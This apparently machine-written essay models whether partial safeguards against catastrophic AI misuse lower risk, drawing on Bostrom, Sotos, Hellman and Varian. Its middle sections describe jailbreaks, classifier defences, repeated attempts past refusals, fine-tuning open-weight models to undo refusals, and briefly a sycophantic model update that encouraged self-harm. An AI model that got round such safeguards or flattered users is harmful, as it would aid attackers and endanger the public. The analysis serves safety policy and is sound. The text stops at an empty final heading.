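# When Stopping Most Bad Actors Does Not Stop Most of the Risk: Partial Safeguards Against Catastrophic Misuse

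## The argument that one attacker is enough

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to kill or injure people on a very large scale. The usual example in writing on artificial intelligence (AI) is a person who gets help from a chatbot in making a biological weapon, though chemical weapons and large cyberattacks also come up. Companies that build AI models try to prevent this by training the models to refuse dangerous requests, adding defences against users who try to trick them into answering, and restricting who may use them. These safeguards are all partial, meaning that some attackers get past them.

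The value of a partial safeguard is easy to see when harms simply add up. A lock that defeats nine burglars in ten, for example, prevents roughly nine burglaries in ten. When a single successful attack would be a disaster, it is harder to tell whether stopping 90 percent of the people who would attempt one removes 90 percent of the risk.

A popular argument leads to the answer no:

1. One successful attack is already a catastrophe.
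2. Any partial safeguard leaves some attackers in place.
3. So a partial safeguard hardly lowers the risk.

Versions of the opening premise are common. An immunologist warned in a Financial Times story, summarised in Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), that "all it will take is one screw-up." Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". He does not draw the argument's conclusion, and he argues in the same essay for putting guardrails on models.

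Nick Bostrom (2019) did draw that conclusion for one kind of case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom imagines a discovery that lets an ordinary person cause mass destruction easily, using materials available everywhere. Some people would use it whatever the penalty. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion. If any one of them can bring civilisation down, reducing their number achieves nothing unless it reaches zero.

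Bostrom also allows for uncertainty about how many attackers it would take. A new weapon might let each user kill a million people, or ten million, or everyone alive, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. On that assumption, halving the group might cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10 percent of a range that spans three to six powers of ten.

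This seems right for the case Bostrom describes, where practically everyone who tries succeeds. But Bostrom makes an exception for the early years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could then make "a meaningful dent" in the risk. AI misuse today looks more like this exception. According to Amodei, a biological attack would probably take weeks or months even with a model's help, and could go wrong along the way.

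### Why the conclusion does not follow

*Expected successes*, written λ (the Greek letter lambda), are the average number of successful attacks over a stated period. λ equals the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds, and it can be larger than one. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of at least one successful attack over the same period. In a *proportional reduction*, cutting attackers, attempts or success rate by x percent lowers catastrophic risk by about x percent. The period matters because a steady risk of 1 percent a year accumulates to almost 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century.

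Suppose that 100 people make one attempt each in a given year, and that each attempt has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.001, and the chance of at least one success is about 1 in 1,000. If a safeguard stops 90 of the 100 people, the expected number of successes falls to 0.0001, and the chance of at least one falls to about 1 in 10,000. The safeguard has removed 90 percent of the risk, to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

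In this example, one success would still be a catastrophe and there are still attackers, so both premises are true. The conclusion is still false, because the argument depends on confusing "one success is enough" with "one attacker is enough". Ten attackers are much less dangerous than a hundred, even if all the attackers in either group will almost certainly fail, though neither group is harmless.

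Measuring risk by expected deaths can change the answer. If every successful attack killed the same number of people, expected deaths would fall in proportion to λ, however large λ is, even if at least one attack was bound to succeed. The "one is enough" argument therefore has most force where the first success does all the possible damage, as in Bostrom's scenario, where civilisation ends.

### Four premises that would rescue it

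A partial safeguard achieves little in some circumstances. Any one of the following four premises would make the conclusion true, and each is an empirical claim.

*So many successes are expected that one is nearly certain.* If each attacker in the example had an even chance, the probability that at least one of the remaining ten would succeed would still be 99.9 percent. This is saturation, and Bostrom's case depends on it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems can be made to behave as intended, makes the related point that even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. That is true, but it isn't much help in estimating the risk of catastrophic misuse, because most of those uses have nothing to do with weapons, and a dangerous answer is still a long way from a successful attack. The relevant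 count is the number of serious attempts, weighted by how likely each is to work.

*The attackers who remain are the dangerous ones.* Suppose that ten of the 100 are skilled, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each, while the other 90 are unskilled, with a 1 in 10 million chance each. A safeguard that stops only those 90 has stopped 90 percent of attackers but less than 1 percent of the risk. There is some reason to expect this kind of pattern. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), taking a freely downloadable model off websites is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated ones can still find copies. Motivated misusers are not necessarily skilled, though, and it would take evidence on actual attackers to show how closely motivation and skill are correlated.

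*Attackers who meet a barrier go elsewhere.* Someone refused by one model may try a competitor's, in which case the safeguard has only redirected the attempt. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of breaking the safeguards of leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and warned that malicious actors could "shop around". Switching models matters less if the alternative is less useful than the model that refused.

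*Attackers who meet a refusal try again.* An earlier update in the same series as Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If the ten attempts were independent and equally promising, each would succeed only about 7 percent of the time. A safeguard could thus stop about 93 percent of attempts but only half of the people who try ten times. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failure and some requests are harder than others, but the share of attempts blocked can still overstate the share of attackers stopped.

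The popular argument leaves out the opposite case, in which an attack may consist of many stages that must all succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines risk as the number of attacks a year, times the chance of completing every stage, times the harm per success. The chance of completing every stage is the product of the chances of getting through each one, given success at all the stages before it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats cyberattacks in much the same way and keeps the number of attackers and the damage per attack as separate quantities.

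Small reductions compound when an attack has to succeed at every stage. A safeguard that lowers the chance of success by 10 percent at each of five stages lowers the chance that the whole attack succeeds by 41 percent. A partial safeguard can therefore reduce the overall risk by a larger percentage than it reduces the chance of success at each stage, though it can also reduce it by a smaller one. The effect is weaker at stages that an attacker can pass by several routes, because closing one route leaves the others open.

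### What the safeguards act on

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Different AI safeguards affect different factors.

Here λ counts only attempts at an attack, which are much larger undertakings than attempts to get past a safeguard. A user who rephrases a rejected question is making another attempt on the safeguard, perhaps a minute after the last. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, count an attempt at an attack only when a person with little relevant experience spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. One such attempt may include hundreds of attempts on the safeguard.

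Keeping an attacker away from a model does not always end the attack, because the attacker may carry on with textbooks, search engines and other sources. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues compare the risk with a safeguarded model to the risk with no model. The difference is the model's *uplift*, the increase in the chance of success from using it, and safeguards on the model can remove at most that amount. If a model doubled an attacker's chance of success, a perfect safeguard would halve it.

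A newly trained language model does not reliably refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further to do so. People rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards answers that get high ratings. Developers can also write principles that rule out help with, say, biological weapons, and train the model to follow them. The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model declines after this training. Deciding which requests are harmful is difficult. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weaknesses of national plans for biological threats, where the answer could help a teacher or an attacker. Refusals mainly lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, because the attacker gets less help from the model. They may also reduce the number of people who try, if they are discouraging enough.

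**Jailbreak resistance.** A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request it is meant to refuse, and a *universal jailbreak* works on nearly all such requests. Universal jailbreaks matter most because a long project raises many questions, and unlocking a single answer is of limited use. One defence is to train the model to refuse known jailbreaks. Another is to add classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system built at Anthropic. A detector that uses little compute checks every exchange, and one that uses more examines only the exchanges the first flags, judging the model's reply together with the question. The system flags about one exchange in 2,000 in ordinary use. In more than 1,700 hours of paid and expert effort to break it, nobody found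 a jailbreak that drew out answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues still say that no defence is perfectly robust.

Such a defence mostly slows attackers down. Clymer and colleagues model this delay by estimating how long evasion takes, adding the time an attack would need anyway, and comparing the total with the time attackers are willing to spend. An attacker who is willing to spend three months and loses two of them to the safeguard gets less done and is less likely to succeed. Others give up, which lowers the number of attempts. However, someone who means no harm may find a jailbreak and post it online, which raises every attacker's chance of success until the developer fixes the weakness.

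**Access controls** are rules on who may use a model or one of its capabilities. The forum writer Ben_N (2026) points out in *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* that the term covers quite different limits: on who can send requests to a model, on who can build a commercial product with it, and on whether anyone outside the company gets the model itself. Developers check customers' identities, reserve some capabilities for vetted users such as biosecurity researchers, close the accounts of people who keep making suspicious requests, and release a model to small groups before larger ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been stepping up access controls and other safeguards against biological misuse, according to OODA Loop's news brief *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*. Identity checks and vetting limit how many attackers can use the model, while bans limit how many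 attempts each attacker can make, provided that identity checks make it hard to come back under a new name.

**Open-weight models.** All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can screen conversations, ban customers and repair faults. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. This greatly benefits researchers and small firms, but it weakens the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Users can leave the classifiers switched off. They can also train the model further to undo its refusals, and known countermeasures can only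 make this laborious. The developer generally cannot see what people do with the model, and cannot take it back. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to its closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, it restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

A developer of open weights therefore has to act mostly before release. The most promising method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The model then never learns that material, so every attacker who downloads the model gets less help. Casper and colleagues report that this method has markedly reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, though one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective.

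## The chance of at least one success, and when it stops falling in proportion

Suppose that N people each make one attempt at an attack, that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that no attempt affects any other. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case there is at least one success. The catastrophic risk, R, is therefore

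R = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − p is almost the same number as e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. At p = 0.01 the two differ by about 0.005 percent. Putting e^(−p) in place of 1 − p turns (1 − p)^N into e^(−pN), and pN is the expected number of successes, λ. That gives a simpler formula:

R ≈ 1 − e^(−λ)

The risk now depends only on the product of N and p. A million attackers with a one-in-a-million chance each are about as dangerous as a hundred attackers with a one-in-a-hundred chance each. Halving the number of attackers reduces the risk as much as halving each one's chance of success.

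An attacker who succeeds changes the outcome only if everyone else fails. When λ is 0.01, there is a 99 percent chance that everyone else fails, so nearly every success that a safeguard prevents would have been the only one. When λ is 5, that chance is below 1 percent, so when a safeguard stops one attacker who would have succeeded, another almost always succeeds anyway.

The *elasticity* of R puts a number on this. It is the percentage by which the risk falls when λ falls by 1 percent, and it equals λ/(e^λ − 1). (The slope of the risk curve is e^(−λ). Multiplying by λ and dividing by R gives the elasticity.) A value of 1 would mean exact proportion. The elasticity is 0.995 when λ is 0.01, then 0.58 at 1, 0.16 at 3 and 0.03 at 5. It describes very small cuts, and larger ones need a direct calculation:

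| Expected successes (λ) | Risk | Risk after halving λ | Fall in risk from halving λ | Fall in risk from cutting λ by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 49.9% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% | 85% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 18% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 37% |

Risk still falls almost in proportion to λ when the chance of catastrophe is nearly one in ten, where halving λ removes 49 percent of the risk. Saturation reduces the benefit of weak safeguards much more than that of strong ones. At λ = 5, stopping half the attackers removes only about 8 percent of the risk, but stopping nine in ten removes 60 percent, because it brings λ down to 0.5.

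A small proportional fall in risk can still be a large fall in percentage points. Halving λ from 5 lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points, while halving it from 0.01 lowers the risk by half a point. The largest fall in points comes when λ starts at about 1.4, where halving it lowers the risk from 75 percent to 50 percent.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely it was that at least one of the 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 would kill as many people as the New York attacks of 11 September 2001. They fitted several curves to the death tolls of the other attacks. Under one curve, any single attack had about a 27 in a million chance of being that large. Over 13,274 attacks, that makes λ about 0.36 and the risk of at least one such attack about 30 percent. Estimates across all the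 curves ranged from 11 to 35 percent.

Clauset and Woodard then forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021 for three levels of terrorism. With 10,000 deadly attacks a year, the same curve gave a 94 percent chance of at least one attack on the scale of 2001. The chance was 46 percent with 2,000 attacks a year and 12 percent with 400. Each step cuts the number of attacks by four fifths, but the first lowers the risk by 51 percent and the second by 75 percent. A curve that makes enormous attacks rarer gives falls of 70 and 78 percent, closer to the four-fifths cut in attacks, because λ is smaller throughout.

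### The period and the measure

A risk of 1 percent a year corresponds to a λ of about 0.01 for one year and about 1 for a century. A safeguard that halves the annual rate lowers the risk by 49.9 percent over the coming year, 38 percent over a century, and 8 percent over five centuries. A claim that a measure cuts catastrophic risk by some percentage therefore means little unless the period is given.

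AI policy tends to assess risk over short periods. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers show that the chance of catastrophe stays below some threshold, for example 0.1 percent, during a "deployment window", after which regulators would assess the system again. At 0.1 percent, reducing λ reduces the chance of catastrophe almost exactly in proportion. But one window follows another, and several developers have windows open at once, so the risk to everybody else depends on the sum of λ across all of these windows.

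How much a safeguard appears to help depends as much on the choice of measure as on the period. At an annual rate of 5 percent, λ over a century is 5. Halving the rate lowers the expected number of catastrophes in the century from 5 to 2.5 and doubles the average wait for the first one, from 20 years to 40. But the chance of at least one in the century falls by only 8 percent. Reporting only that last figure will make the safeguard look useless, even though catastrophes come half as often.

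In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, illustrates the risk of nuclear war by supposing a 1-in-500 chance of a third world war each year. A child born today would then face a risk of close to 1 in 6 over an 80-year life, even though the expected wait of 500 years sounds comfortable. The λ for that lifetime is only 0.16, so halving the annual chance would still come close to halving the child's risk.

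If the first catastrophe would end civilisation, there would be no later ones to count, but the waiting time until the first is still meaningful and still responds in proportion.

### How long civilisation would last: Sotos and Cooper

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, measures danger by waiting time. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, supposes that some number of people or groups, E, are each able to end civilisation, and that each does so with the same small probability P in any given year. Civilisation survives y years only if none of the E does it in any of them. The chance of that, C(y), is

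C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

which is the chance that every attempt fails, with each attacker-year counted as one attempt. Setting C(y) to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, the point by which collapse is as likely as not. It is about 0.7/(EP) years.

If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to do it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year, civilisation has a median of 231 years left. With 30,000, the median is 23 years. To estimate how many people might have the knowledge, Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. About 180,000 people wrote five or more papers between 2008 and 2015 that had "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. With that many people and the same yearly chance for each, the median is 3.8 years.

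The arithmetic is correct, so the conclusion depends on the inputs. Nobody has shown that writing five papers on genetic techniques equips a person to end civilisation. Sotos grants that money may be the real constraint and repeats the calculation for the 2,755 people and families who own at least a billion dollars, which gives 251 years. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, although Sotos suspects it is too low for people who have the ability. As a rough check, if 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation every year since 2015, λ for the eleven years would be about 2, and civilisation would have had roughly a 14 percent chance of lasting until now. Its survival is only weak evidence against the inputs, partly because nobody would be doing the calculation if civilisation had collapsed.

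Even if these alarming inputs are right, partial safeguards would still reduce the risk a good deal. With an annual λ of 0.18, halving the number of capable people would cut the next year's risk by 48 percent and move the median time to the first success from 3.8 years to 7.7. It would also lower the ten-year risk from 83 percent to 59 percent, and cutting the number by 90 percent would lower it to 16 percent.

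Sotos also uses the model to argue that a hostile superintelligent AI would add little to the danger from people. Adding one entity to 3,000 shortens median survival by 28 days, and adding one to 30,000 shortens it by less than seven hours. Removing half the attackers doubles median survival in either case, so these figures don't imply that removing attackers hardly helps once there are many. A single attacker matters less in the larger group partly because one in 30,000 is a tenth of the share that one in 3,000 is.

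Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already argued that every society that reaches the space age soon learns to engineer its own genetic chemistry, and then destroys itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Cooper offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. Sotos's formula also leads to eventual collapse for any E and P above zero, but how soon depends on their product. If EP were a thousandth of the figure for 180,000 people, the median time to collapse would be 3,800 years, which is too long to match Cooper's "soon".

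Another difficulty, as *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) notes, is that self-destruction can explain the silence only if it is extremely reliable, and a rate of 99 percent would hardly help. This is the same saturation effect, with civilisations in place of attackers. If a galaxy would otherwise contain a million civilisations, destroying 99 percent of them leaves 10,000, so the chance that at least one exists is almost unchanged. Cooper's explanation requires nearly every society to fail, but protecting one society requires much less, and Cooper goes on to discuss short-term ways of preventing bioterrorism.

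### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the fullest defence of the saturated case. The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

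Several kinds of technology could make the hypothesis true. The kind that concerns individual attackers is based on a thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

The argument starts from the premise that some technology will be destructive enough and easy enough to use to threaten civilisation. Bostrom allows more of one quality to make up for less of the other. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release a pathogen that kills billions with the same effort, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Whether the premise holds depends on what nature permits, and no one yet knows.

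Bostrom's next premise is that any person picked at random has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. If enough people are capable of it, some will almost certainly act, so Bostrom expects an apocalyptic residual. That inference depends on the size of the capable group. If one person in a million has the motive, a group of 3,000 specialists contains 0.003 such people on average, and the law of large numbers does not guarantee that it contains even one.

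The remaining premise is that the police cannot stop nearly all of those who try. Bostrom builds this into the default condition, so a world with very effective surveillance falls outside the argument. Bostrom also mentions much weaker, partial protections, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone else instead of selling the machines.

Partial measures can still be useful even if all three premises hold. If "within a few years" means a median of three years for Bostrom's pathogen, the annual λ is about 0.23, and halving the number of capable teams would cut the coming year's risk by 47 percent. Civilisation would still have a median of only six years left.

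The bombs are a different case, because no single bomb would end civilisation. Bostrom expects hundreds of people each to destroy at least one city. Suppose that civilisation is devastated if at least 100 cities are destroyed, and that the expected number is 120. If the attackers act independently, the chance of reaching 100 is about 97 percent. Halving the expected number to 60 reduces that chance to less than one in 100,000. When a catastrophe requires many successes and the expected number is not far above the threshold, a partial cut in that number can reduce the chance of catastrophe by a much larger proportion. If the expected number were 400, halving it would leave devastation practically certain, although it would spare 200 cities on average.

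### Attempts that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent. The most serious objection to them is that real attempts share causes. Suppose 100 attackers all rely on one method, which has a 1 percent chance of working, and if it works for one, it works for all. The expected number of successes is 1, and the formula gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The true chance is 1 percent, because the attackers all succeed or all fail. Removing 99 of them would not lower it.

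Dependence of this kind thus makes the danger smaller than the formula implies and makes removing attackers less useful. But a shared cause stops the risk from falling in proportion to the number of attackers only when it would make at least one success likely. If a working method gave each of the 100 attackers only a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, λ would be 0.01 when the method works and zero when it does not, and halving the number of attackers would again halve the risk.

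One attempt may also provoke others. White's (2013) comment on Clauset and Woodard, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, points to "self-exciting" models, in which each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks, as an earthquake brings aftershocks. Researchers have fitted such models to airline hijackings, insurgent attacks in Iraq, and terrorism in Southeast Asia and Colombia. Bostrom expects something similar because the first attack with an easy bomb would put the idea in everybody's mind.

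Imitation can make a partial safeguard more valuable. Suppose that each attempt inspires, on average, half an attempt by someone else. One original attempt then leads to an average of two in all, counting imitators of imitators. If a safeguard keeps half of all would-be attackers from trying, originals and imitators alike, the expected total falls by two thirds, from 2 to about 0.67. The reduction is this large only if people who give up inspire nobody. If only successful attempts inspire imitators, imitation doesn't affect the chance of at least one success.

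The formula also requires known rates, though they need not be constant. If the rate changes predictably, λ is the sum of the yearly rates. But predicting the rate is hard, as White illustrates with American presidents. Assassins killed three of the ten who held office between 1865 and 1901. Someone projecting that record forward in 1902 would have expected five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

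Several statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from a single distribution, according to *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), which introduced the Clauset and Woodard paper and the comments on it. Clauset and Woodard write that it would be foolish to believe this assumption in a very strong sense, but they find that it fits worldwide data over decades. They also point out that their database contains only attacks that happened, so their estimates assume past levels of prevention.

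The formula leaves out defenders who learn. If each attempt has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, about 100,000 attempts will fail, on average, before one succeeds. Even if the authorities noticed only one failure in a thousand, they would have about a hundred warnings to help them find out what people were trying and block it. If each attempt has an even chance, only one will fail, on average, before the first success. The formula therefore overstates the long-run risk most where attacks are hard. Attackers also learn from failures, and which side learns faster is an empirical question.

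### Not knowing how many successes to expect

Nobody knows λ for catastrophic misuse to within a factor of two, and perhaps not to within a factor of a hundred. Nuclear war has been studied for much longer, yet Hellman tries to estimate its annual chance only to the nearest power of ten. Putting the average of the plausible values of λ into the formula gives the wrong answer.

The blog Slate Star Codex illustrates the error with a coin toss that decides whether the universe holds ten billion alien civilisations or none. The chance of an empty sky is one half, but an empty sky looks astonishing if we consider only the average of five billion civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* applies the same reasoning to real scientific uncertainty and finds that humans were never very unlikely to be alone in the galaxy.

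For attackers, suppose that λ over some period has a 5 percent chance of being 10 and is otherwise 0.001, which gives an average of about 0.5. If λ were known to be 0.5, the risk would be 39 percent, and halving λ would cut that risk by 44 percent. With λ uncertain, the risk is only about 5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that λ is 10. Halving both possible values of λ cuts this risk by less than 2 percent, while reducing both by 90 percent cuts it by 38 percent.

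Differences between attackers do not have this effect. Sotos shows that an attacker three times as likely to succeed as the rest counts as three attackers, as long as nobody's annual chance is above about one in ten. Suppose λ is 3. If half the attackers have twice the average chance of success and the other half have none, λ is still 3, the risk is still about 95 percent, and halving the number of attackers in each group still cuts the risk by 18 percent. Suppose instead that all the attackers have the same chance of success, but it is equally likely to be zero or twice that average. The risk is then 50 percent, and halving the number of attackers cuts it by under 5 percent. Differences between attackers do matter when a safeguard stops mainly the unskilled ones, because stopping them barely lowers λ.

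Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent comes from this kind of uncertainty. But being very unsure about λ makes partial safeguards less effective only to the extent that λ might be well above 1. Suppose that λ could be anywhere from one in a thousand to 1,000, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving it cuts the risk by 9 percent. If λ could instead be anywhere from one in a million to 1, the uncertainty still spans six powers of ten, but halving λ cuts the risk by 44 percent. So Bostrom and a defender of partial safeguards disagree mainly about how seriously to take the possibility that many attacks would succeed.

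### What delay is worth

A safeguard that cannot prevent a catastrophe forever may still delay it. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman argues that delay is not enough. Someone who plays Russian roulette every day with a six-chambered revolver will live three times as long, on average, as someone using a two-chambered one, but Hellman writes that "your death is merely delayed". He likewise argues that cutting the world's nuclear weapons from 50,000 to 25,000 would not make war any less inevitable.

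The conclusion holds only for a game that never ends. If the player can stop after ten pulls, the chance of surviving depends heavily on the number of chambers. It is 16 percent with six chambers and 85 percent with sixty.

Bostrom describes technological dangers as vulnerabilities that open and close. One opens when somebody discovers an easy means of destruction, and it closes when a protective technology makes the damage tolerable. Suppose a catastrophic attack arrives at a steady rate of r per year and an adequate defence at a steady rate of d per year. The chance that the attack comes first is r/(r + d). With Sotos's rate of 0.18 and a defence that takes ten years on average (d = 0.1), the chance is 64 percent. Halving the attack rate lowers it to 47 percent, and a 90 percent cut lowers it to 15 percent. The reduction is nearly proportional when attacks arrive much more slowly than defences.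 If r were 0.01, for example, halving it would lower the chance from 9.1 percent to 4.8 percent.

If no defence ever comes, d is zero and the attack comes first whatever anyone does about r. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be such a case. For biology, Sotos expects defence to arrive late and be weaker. Microbes can spread before anyone develops a countermeasure, repairing a body is harder than damaging it, and defenders must prepare for every attack while an attacker needs only one to succeed.

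The number of capable attackers may also grow. If it doubles every five years, a safeguard that halves the attack rate a single time sets the danger back five years. Defenders can use those years to work on vaccines, air filtration and systems for detecting new diseases, because none of these has to wait for an attack. Sotos counts the speed at which microbes spread against the defence, but that speed is a reason to have these measures ready beforehand.

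## Weakest link, best shot and total effort

Sotos's point that defenders must prepare for every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed, resembles the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. People apply that saying to three different situations, and a defender should act differently in each.

People sometimes say "weakest link" when they mean that many people may attempt an attack and one success would be a catastrophe. No particular attacker is the weak link in that case, so a defender should reduce the expected number of successes, λ, wherever that is cheapest.

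At other times they mean that one defender among many has left a gap. Suppose five companies sell a hazardous product and four of them check their customers. An attacker who knows this will buy from the fifth. Better checks at the other four would achieve nothing, so all further effort should go into adding checks at the fifth.

Attacks can also have a weakest link. An attack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails, so a defender who makes one step impossible can ignore the other nine. The defender should choose the step that is easiest to block, which may well be one that attackers already find hard.

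Much of the appeal of the popular argument against partial safeguards comes from confusing these situations. Closing four of five gaps may well stop nobody, but that doesn't mean stopping four of five attackers achieves nothing.

### Three rules for combining efforts

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out several ways a group's protection can depend on its members' separate efforts. Under *total effort*, protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Under *weakest link* it depends only on the smallest effort, and under *best shot* only on the largest. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was an island ringed by dikes, where the sea comes in over the lowest one.

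Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. If a wall's strength depends on its builders' combined work, the city's safety depends on total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over the lowest stretch, safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot.

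In Varian's model, two parties choose efforts x1 and x2. A party that values a working system at v, and pays c for each unit of its own effort x, can expect a payoff of

P(F(x1, x2))v − cx

F combines the two efforts into a level of protection by taking their sum, their minimum or their maximum. P is the probability that the system does not fail. It rises with F, but each extra unit of protection raises P by less than the one before.

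The rules work in the same way for larger groups. Suppose that three AI developers put efforts of 9, 9 and 2 into their safeguards:

| Rule | Protection now | One more unit from a developer at 9 | One more unit from the developer at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Best shot | 9 | 10 | 9 |

To turn these levels into numbers of attackers, suppose there are 300 attackers and each unit of a developer's effort stops 5 percent of those who use its model. If 100 attackers use each model and never switch, then 55, 55 and 90 get through, 200 in all. This is the total effort case, and one more unit from any developer stops five more attackers.

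If all 300 attackers go to the least protected model, 270 get through. One more unit of effort on that model stops another 15, while one more unit on any other model stops nobody. Best shot would apply if attackers had to get past all three safeguards in turn and anyone a weak safeguard stopped would also fail against a stronger one. In that case 165 get through, and only extra effort by one of the leading developers lowers the number.

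A partial safeguard can still be worthwhile under the weakest-link rule, provided it is at the weakest developer. Raising the third developer from 2 to 9 would cut the number who get through from 270 to 165, or by 39 percent. If those who get through are equally likely to succeed, and no one else can succeed, λ also falls by 39 percent. The rule implies only that effort at the other two developers is worthless. It also assumes that attackers can switch freely between developers and that the models are equally useful to them.

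### Why the least motivated party sets the level

Varian's model also explains why one developer might stay at 2. Suppose the system holds with probability 1 − e^(−F), and all three developers value a working system at 10. Each unit of effort costs 1 for each of the first two developers and 5 for the third.

A developer whose own effort decided the outcome would add effort until further effort cost more than it was worth. With this formula, that happens when reliability reaches 1 − c/v. The first two developers, whose benefit is ten times their unit cost, would choose 90 percent reliability. The third, whose benefit is only twice its unit cost, would choose 50 percent.

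Under the weakest-link rule, the system settles at 50 percent reliability, because the third developer does not want to go higher and extra effort by the others would change nothing. Varian notes that any lower common level is also stable, since nobody gains by moving up alone, but treats the highest stable level as the likely outcome because everyone prefers it. Under total effort or best shot, a party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work while the rest free-ride, so reliability would be 90 percent.

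Adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable if their costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs. Suppose that one developer in ten has a ratio of two and the rest have a ratio of ten. A group of three then has a 27 percent chance of including at least one low-ratio developer, and a group of 20 has an 88 percent chance. But Varian finds that if all the parties are identical, their number does not affect reliability. In this model, the spread of AI to more developers therefore weakens protection to the extent that the newcomers care less about misuse or find safeguards more costly.

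Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, found that even a group of identical parties can be fragile. If each has a 1 percent chance of dropping its protection entirely, the chance that at least one will do so is about 3 percent in a group of three and 63 percent in a group of 100. The formula is the same as the one for catastrophic risk, with defenders in place of attackers. The others can foresee this, so "the slightest rumor" of a defection is enough to make everyone stop protecting the system and insure themselves instead, for example by backing up their data, which has no equivalent for a population facing a pandemic.

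Grossklags and colleagues distinguish the weakest link from a "weakest target", where the attacker harms only the least protected party. Each party then has a strong reason to stay slightly better protected than the weakest, and the group usually spends more on protection than is best for it. Car theft may work this way, but catastrophic misuse of AI does not, because a developer whose model helped someone cause a pandemic would be no more likely to suffer from the disease than anyone else. The developer might face lawsuits and disgrace, but developers would compete much less to avoid being the easiest target.

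### Due care and strict liability

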